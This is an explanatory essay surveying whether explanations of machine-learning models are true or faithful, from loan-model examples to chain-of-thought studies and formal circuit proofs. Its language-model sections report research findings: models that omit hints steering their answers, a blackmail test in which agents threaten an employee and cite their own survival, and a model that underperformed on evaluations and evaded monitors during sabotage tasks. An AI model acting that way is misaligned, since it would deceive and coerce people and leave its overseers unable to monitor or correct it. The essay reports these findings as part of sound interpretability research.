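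The proved limit is much weaker than these results. For credit approvals, it would allow about half of the covered inputs to be exceptions. However, the measured shares come from a neighbourhood that includes inputs no real person could match. The researchers split each numerical feature into ranges and gave each range its own yes-or-no feature. Switching these features independently can put a person in two age ranges at once or in none.

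### Averaging over everyone

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for the features that best explain a model's decisions about all applicants. They score a set of features by the probability that two random applicants who agree on those features get the same decision.

In the loan model, two random applicants with high incomes get the same decision with probability

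*(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8*

Two applicants with low incomes also get the same decision with probability 5/8, so income alone scores 5/8. If two applicants agree on both income and employment, these settle the decision half the time, when both are favourable or both are unfavourable. Otherwise the decision depends on debt, and the two applicants get the same decision with probability 1/2. Income and employment together therefore score 3/4. Adding employment raises the average score, even though it makes the explanation of our applicant's approval worse. In general, adding a feature never lowers the average.

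The algorithm by Koriche and Bounia only needs to query the model. It finds, with a probability that the user chooses, a set of features whose score is within a chosen margin of the best possible score for sets of that size. On nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs. A simpler method, which adds the most helpful feature at each step, found it in 211.

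Here too, the results are better than the guarantee. The margin in these tests was 0.35, which is a weak guarantee because scores for two classes only range from 0.5 to 1. The researchers also used a hundredth of the samples their proof requires.

The proof assumes that the features are independent, and Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that this misses the complex dependencies in real data. For a model trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, the best three questions were whether someone is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Two people with the same three answers get different predictions about 14% of the time. But this figure includes people who are both over 31 and under 25, because the calculation treats the two age questions as unrelated.

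### A tolerance for numerical outputs

A model that returns a number rarely gives two people exactly the same output. Suppose a bank's model starts from an interest rate of 10% and subtracts three points for a high income, two for having no debt and half a point for long employment. Our applicant has a high income and no debt but has not been employed for long, so she pays 5%. All three facts affect her rate, so only an explanation that lists all three guarantees exactly 5%.

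A shorter explanation can be true if the bank allows a tolerance *e*. The explanation then has to guarantee that every covered input *x* satisfies

*|f(x) − f(v)| ≤ e*

| Tolerance | Minimal explanation | Rates it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | high income, no debt, short employment | 5% |
| 0.5 points | high income, no debt | 4.5% to 5% |
| 2 points | high income | 4.5% to 7% |
| 5 points | none of her facts | 4.5% to 10% |

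A tolerance doesn't require a probability distribution, because the claim still has to hold for every covered input. The deletion algorithm also works as usual, since freeing a feature can only widen the range of outputs. But the bank has to state the tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, every applicant's rate counts as close enough to 5%, so the explanation is uninformative.

An average error, like the one Koriche and colleagues minimise, gives a weaker guarantee. If all inputs are equally likely, the rates for people with high incomes differ from 5% by one point on average, but someone with a high income, debts and a short time in her job pays two points more.

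### The confidence behind a guaranteed class

Many classifiers also calculate a number and compare it with a threshold. An explanation that guarantees the class guarantees only which side of the threshold the number is on. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) show in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* that this can hide large differences in confidence. One of their models, trained on the adult data, assigned a person to a class with a confidence of 0.98. A minimal sufficient reason with five facts guaranteed the class, but it also covered inputs for which the model's confidence was only 0.51.

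Chagas and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest confidence among all the inputs an explanation covers. They use a solver to find the covered input whose score is closest to the threshold, instead of only checking whether any score crosses it. A user can set a minimum for this confidence, and the deletion algorithm then keeps every feature needed to stay above it. The algorithm remains reliable because freeing more features can never raise the lowest confidence. For the person in the example, the researchers required the score, before conversion to a confidence, to stay at or above half its original value. The new explanation had six facts instead of five and guaranteed a confidence of at least 0.89.

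They repeated this with boosted-tree models on four datasets, explaining 100 instances from each class. The table gives the averages for the positive class, first for ordinary explanations and then for explanations that preserve at least 75% of the original score.

| Dataset | Model's confidence in the instance | Guaranteed by ordinary explanation (facts) | Guaranteed with the 75% rule (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
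| MAGIC | 0.84 | 0.59 (3.5) | 0.81 (5.3) |
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.58 (4.9) | 0.84 (6.7) |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 (3.3) | 0.99 (8.0) |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.52 (13.3) | 0.89 (19.1) |

Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest, although explanations for the Mushroom dataset more than doubled in length. But for 1% to 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and class, they found an explanation of the same length that guaranteed a higher confidence.

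These guarantees concern the confidence the model outputs. If the model is overconfident, an explanation can be true of the model and still mislead someone about how often its predictions are correct.

### Is "right with probability 0.95" a true statement?

Defenders of probabilistic explanations can point out that "right with probability 0.95" is an exact claim. Once someone specifies the distribution, the precision is a definite number, and a program can often calculate it for a decision tree. "If all eight inputs are equally likely, the model approves three quarters of the applicants with high incomes" is strictly true, and it remains true when the model refuses one of those applicants.

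Such claims can also be checked with relatively little data. By Hoeffding's bound, 738 randomly sampled covered applicants are enough to estimate the precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. The sample has to come from the distribution specified in the claim.

Critics can accept all of this and still object that we learn little about any one person from the precision. A deterministic model either always approves a given applicant or always refuses her, so a precision of 0.95 describes only the group, unlike the 0.9 probability of approval in the randomised loan model. The exceptions to "high income" are always the same people, all of whom have debts and have been in their jobs only a short time, and they gain nothing by applying again with the same details.

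The model approved the applicant who receives the explanation, so she isn't an exception when she reads it. She becomes one if she takes on debts, thinking her high income is enough, and then applies for another loan.

The distribution is a further weakness, because it is usually a guess. Wang and colleagues assume that their circuit is accurate, and Koriche and Bounia assume independent features. A bank could also choose a distribution that flatters its explanation. By treating all inputs as equally likely, it could report a precision of 75% for "high income" even if the figure for its real applicants were 19%. Even an honest figure goes out of date when different people start to apply.

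A bank that relies on a probabilistic explanation therefore has to disclose the precision, the distribution behind it, and whether it calculated or estimated the figure. If the bank writes only "approved because of high income", the applicant may well read that as a rule without exceptions. Where possible, the bank should also say who the exceptions are. A solver can find them as it finds any other counterexample, and a few extra words are sometimes enough to describe them. For example, "high income, unless you have both debts and a short time in your job" has no exceptions and covers more people than "high income and no debt".

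If the guaranteed explanation has six or nine conditions, those who insist on a guarantee also need evidence that applicants can understand and use it. They need to show that the exceptions to the shorter explanation could really occur. If the only exceptions were people both over 31 and under 25, the extra conditions would make the explanation harder to read without protecting anyone.

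## Can explanations of large language models meet the requirement?

A large language model computes with rounded numbers, usually draws its words at random, and is far too big for the solvers that prove explanations of small image classifiers correct. Much of the research on these models therefore measures how faithful an explanation is instead of asking whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for this change in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

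Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They thought it was unproductive for researchers to keep using counterexamples to show that explanation methods weren't faithful. In their view, an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and there must be inputs on which it departs from the model's reasoning. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and suggest grading faithfulness instead. It could be graded by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or by region of the input space, so that people could rely on a method for some inputs even if it fails for others.

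Like Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, this argument does not account for explanations that are partial but true. Its practical point is stronger, because a true partial statement about a large language model is of little use if nobody can show that it is true.

However, a score, like precision, describes only the group, and a counterexample lowers it without refuting anything. Somebody also has to decide how high a score is enough, which Jacovi and Goldberg left to future research. Grading by region is less of a problem, because anyone who can say where a method is reliable has stated its coverage, and a claim about those inputs can again be true or false.

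### What a model writes about its own answers

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer. Suppose a bank uses one to assess our applicant, and it approves her and adds, "She has a high income and no debt, so she can afford the repayments." We can read this as an argument for the approval or as a report of the process that led to it, a distinction Owain Evans and colleagues draw in *Truthful AI* (2021). The argument may be good however the model reached its answer, but the report is true only if her income and lack of debt led the model to approve her.

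Reasoning models also write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more plausibly a report of how the model reached its answer, because each word the model writes affects the words that follow. But it can still leave out something that influenced the answer.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

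They also trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint is incomplete, in the terms of Kulesza and colleagues, but each statement in it could still be sound. It becomes false if it implies that the facts it lists determined the answer, because the model answered differently when it had the same facts without the hint.

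Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks with no added hints. One sign is that a model changes its argument to defend the same answer to two logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length did better than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

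### Do these explanations help people predict the model?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. They argue that tests with planted hints are becoming less useful, because newer models are influenced by the hints less often. They instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

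They gave 18 models descriptions of cases from seven datasets and asked each model to choose between two answers, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models, the predictors, then guessed what it would answer in a similar case that differed in one or two features. They guessed once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

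*score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. An explanation that allowed perfect prediction would score 1, and a misleading one would score below zero.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information specific to the model that gave them by replacing each one with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table gives the average scores for the top three models in each family.

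| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, because in every family the models' own explanations helped predictors more than an outsider's did. But the difference is small. Explanations from an outsider given only the question and the answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the help could come from a sensible argument for the answer.

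Some of the explanations were clearly false as general statements. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle covers both cases, so the second answer is a counterexample. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

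Random sampling accounts for some of these failures. Each model answered each question only once, so an unusual draw could contradict an explanation that describes the model's usual behaviour. Mayne and colleagues therefore questioned two of the models repeatedly. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the models' explanations scored about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall and a seventh of Gemma's.

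An average like this can hide poor performance in one area. The score was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not be enough for safety-critical uses, which require worst-case guarantees. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, and they don't know whether the results would hold for a model that did.

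*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical of self-explanations and the tests used to assess them. It objects that the tests treat a single run as definitive, although the same model can give different answers and explanations in response to the same prompt. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can lower a model's performance. The request may therefore change the answer being explained.

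### Running the reasoning again

A chain of thought is one sample from the huge number that the model could have written for the same prompt. Suppose the bank's model writes, "Her short employment worries me," and then refuses our applicant. This single run can't show that the sentence led to the refusal, even though it came first, because the model might have refused her just as often without it.

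Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) test such claims by resampling. They cut the chain before the sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and select the continuations that start with a sentence of different meaning. If the model refuses about as often in these as it does with the original sentence, the sentence made little difference. Unlike the replays by Chatzi and colleagues, this method uses new random draws, so it measures how the sentence changes the probabilities, not what would have happened in the original run without the sentence.

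A model often regenerates a deleted idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues keep removing the idea until it no longer reappears, and count how many removals this takes. They then measure the effect using only the continuations in which the idea never returns.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a well-known test in which a model, acting as an agent in a fictional company, can blackmail an employee by threatening to reveal his affair. The chains of thought sometimes contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which seem to explain the blackmail. In all four models tested, these sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The average effect was a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means that two distributions are identical. For two equally likely outcomes, a value of 0.002 corresponds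 to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan for the blackmail had a larger effect.

"It blackmailed him because it wrote that its survival came first" is therefore probably false of these models. Something like self-preservation may still have influenced them, because resampling tests only what the model wrote, and the hint experiments show that models can act on things they don't mention. The estimates for single sentences are also rough. By Hoeffding's bound, even 100 usable continuations estimate a probability only to within about 14 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the averages over many sentences are more reliable.

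Researchers had previously tested chains of thought by editing them by hand. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns, and found that handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated through resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. The handwritten sentences didn't fit the rest of the model's reasoning, and often had no effect on later reasoning or were overridden by it. So a hand edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the reasoning text doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

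Resampling can also show how an unmentioned hint affects a model's answer. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a hint had made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt that had no hint, then its first two, and so on, and let the model continue 100 times from each point. The model gave the wrong answer more often as they pasted more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual.

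The hint affected many small choices along the way, such as whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The written steps did lead to the answer, but they don't show why the model took those steps and not others.

This matters for people whom such models assess. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. The names affected how the model reasoned, though models almost never mention such influences. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards rejection. A candidate who read "overqualified" in the model's chain of thought would learn of something that counted against her, but not whether her name had made the remark more likely. To find out, someone would have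 to run the model many times with different names on the résumé.

### Can reasoning text still expose bad behaviour?

AI companies also read models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a chain of thought serves this purpose. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its chain of thought leaves out key factors.

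OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control the content of its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's fuller documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

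OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and in its other evaluations Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol. But the better a model can control its reasoning text, the weaker that text is as evidence of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

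The text may also come to contain less of the reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by this choice, less because of Astra itself than because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

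### Matching a network to an algorithm

The alternative is to look inside the network and explain its behaviour by proposing an algorithm that it carries out. Experiments on inputs and outputs can't settle whether the network carries out that particular algorithm, as the three programs for the loan model showed, but experiments that change values inside the network might.

The usual framework is called causal abstraction, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define it precisely. Suppose someone claims that a network trained on the loan decisions first counts the favourable facts among income and debt, then adds one for long employment, and approves if the total is at least two. We can call the first count *v*. The test has five steps:

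1. Choose the part of the network that supposedly stores *v*.
2. Run the network on one applicant.
3. Run it on a second applicant and record the *activations*, the numbers that the units in this part compute.
4. Run the first applicant again, but replace the activations in this part with the recorded ones.
5. Check whether the network's decision matches the algorithm's decision after the same swap.

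| Case | *v* | Long employment | Total | Algorithm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant: low income, debts, long employment | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| Second applicant: high income, debts, short employment | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| First applicant with the second's *v* | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |

The network refuses both applicants, so an approval after the swap would be good evidence that this part of the network stores *v*. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps that come out as predicted.

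A network rarely keeps a quantity like *v* in a few separate units. It may spread the quantity across a whole layer, mixed with others. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and then reverse the map. They train the map so that as many swaps as possible give the right result. In most studies the map is linear, so it can do little more than rotate the activations.

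The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map, however. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The two most important are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that every output can be produced by setting a layer's activations suitably. Roughly, a flexible map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables, and after the swap set the activations to values that produce the output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, a perfect score is not evidence of how the network normally computes.

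Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the problem also arises in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. They tested it on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learned the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm almost perfectly matched even models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

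One reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, as we would expect from a useful test. Sutter and colleagues agree that this restriction avoids their result, but point out that it assumes networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. A linear test could therefore reject a true explanation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

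One could also object that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, as they acknowledge, and might fail on new inputs. But their experiments scored the maps on examples not used for training, so some flexible maps do work on new inputs.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations aren't unique even in tiny networks. They studied networks that compute simple logical functions, which are small enough for researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and an algorithm could match it in more than one place.

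If two of these explanations give incompatible accounts of the network's internal process, they can't both be true, even though both pass the tests. The test results are still facts about the network. It can be true that replacing these activations changes the decision in a particular way, whichever algorithm we prefer as an explanation, but such replacements can't establish that the network counts favourable facts.

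### Circuits with proofs

Swap tests also cover only a sample of cases, so they can miss a counterexample. Some researchers have tried to get guarantees back by combining the study of a network's internals with formal proof.

In an early attempt, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list, and proved a lower limit on the accuracy of each. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, one could prove a model's exact accuracy by running the model on all of the nearly 17 million possible lists, but this would not explain how it works. A shorter proof has to use such an explanation, for example that the model gives more weight to larger numbers.

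Wherever the account is imprecise, the proof must allow for the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. The guarantee therefore measures how good the explanation is, and it holds for every input. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful accounts gave better guarantees. They also found that small errors without a clear pattern add up as the proof proceeds, which makes it hard to extend the method to larger models.

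*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves claims about *circuits*, parts of a network that are thought to perform a particular task. To test a circuit, researchers usually fix the rest of the network at constant values, often zero, and check on some examples that the output stays nearly the same. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to check whether any input in a region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

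To find a circuit, they use the deletion procedure on the network's components, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the rest still meets the tolerance. They ran it on four image networks and found about 100 circuits for each. The components are single neurons in the digit network and image filters in the others. The table compares these circuits with those the same procedure finds when it checks only sample images.

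| Images | Components in network | Components in proved circuit | Average time for proved circuit | Sample-based circuits that held throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 9.5% |
| Digits | 31 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Objects | 72 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 46.5% |

The sample-based method took less than a second and found slightly smaller circuits, but most of them failed somewhere in the region, much like Anchors' rules in the earlier audits.

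However, the proofs cover very little. For the three classifiers, each circuit applies only to three images of the same class and tiny variations of them. For traffic signs, the largest allowed change was 0.001, again less than one brightness step. The main guarantee is only that the score for the correct class stays within a tolerance of 2 points for digits and objects and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit could meet this condition and still choose a different class, so Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter condition that keeps the winning class ahead of its closest rival.

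Setting the rest of the network to zero is also a weakness, because those components might never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, that the circuit gives nearly the same output on the chosen images when the rest of the network is set to any values that inputs in the region can produce. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the rest to zero met this condition.

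The second guarantee also helps with finding minimal circuits. Suppose a network computes

*ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x*

with one unit for each term. The first two units cancel each other out, so the third is enough by itself. But for positive *x*, removing either of the first two alone changes the output, so the deletion procedure keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit has to meet both guarantees at once, the second over a region at least as large as the first, and if any combination of values that the components can take separately can also occur together. Under these conditions, adding a component never breaks a circuit, and the deletion procedure finds a minimal one.

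All four networks are small, and none is a language model. The digit network has 10,479 parameters. The smallest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested has about 3,000 times as many, and it still couldn't learn to complete the sentence about the mango. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. To be useful for a language model, a guarantee would also have to specify a suitable region of prompts, because changing one word can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a slightly brighter picture of a digit still shows the same digit.
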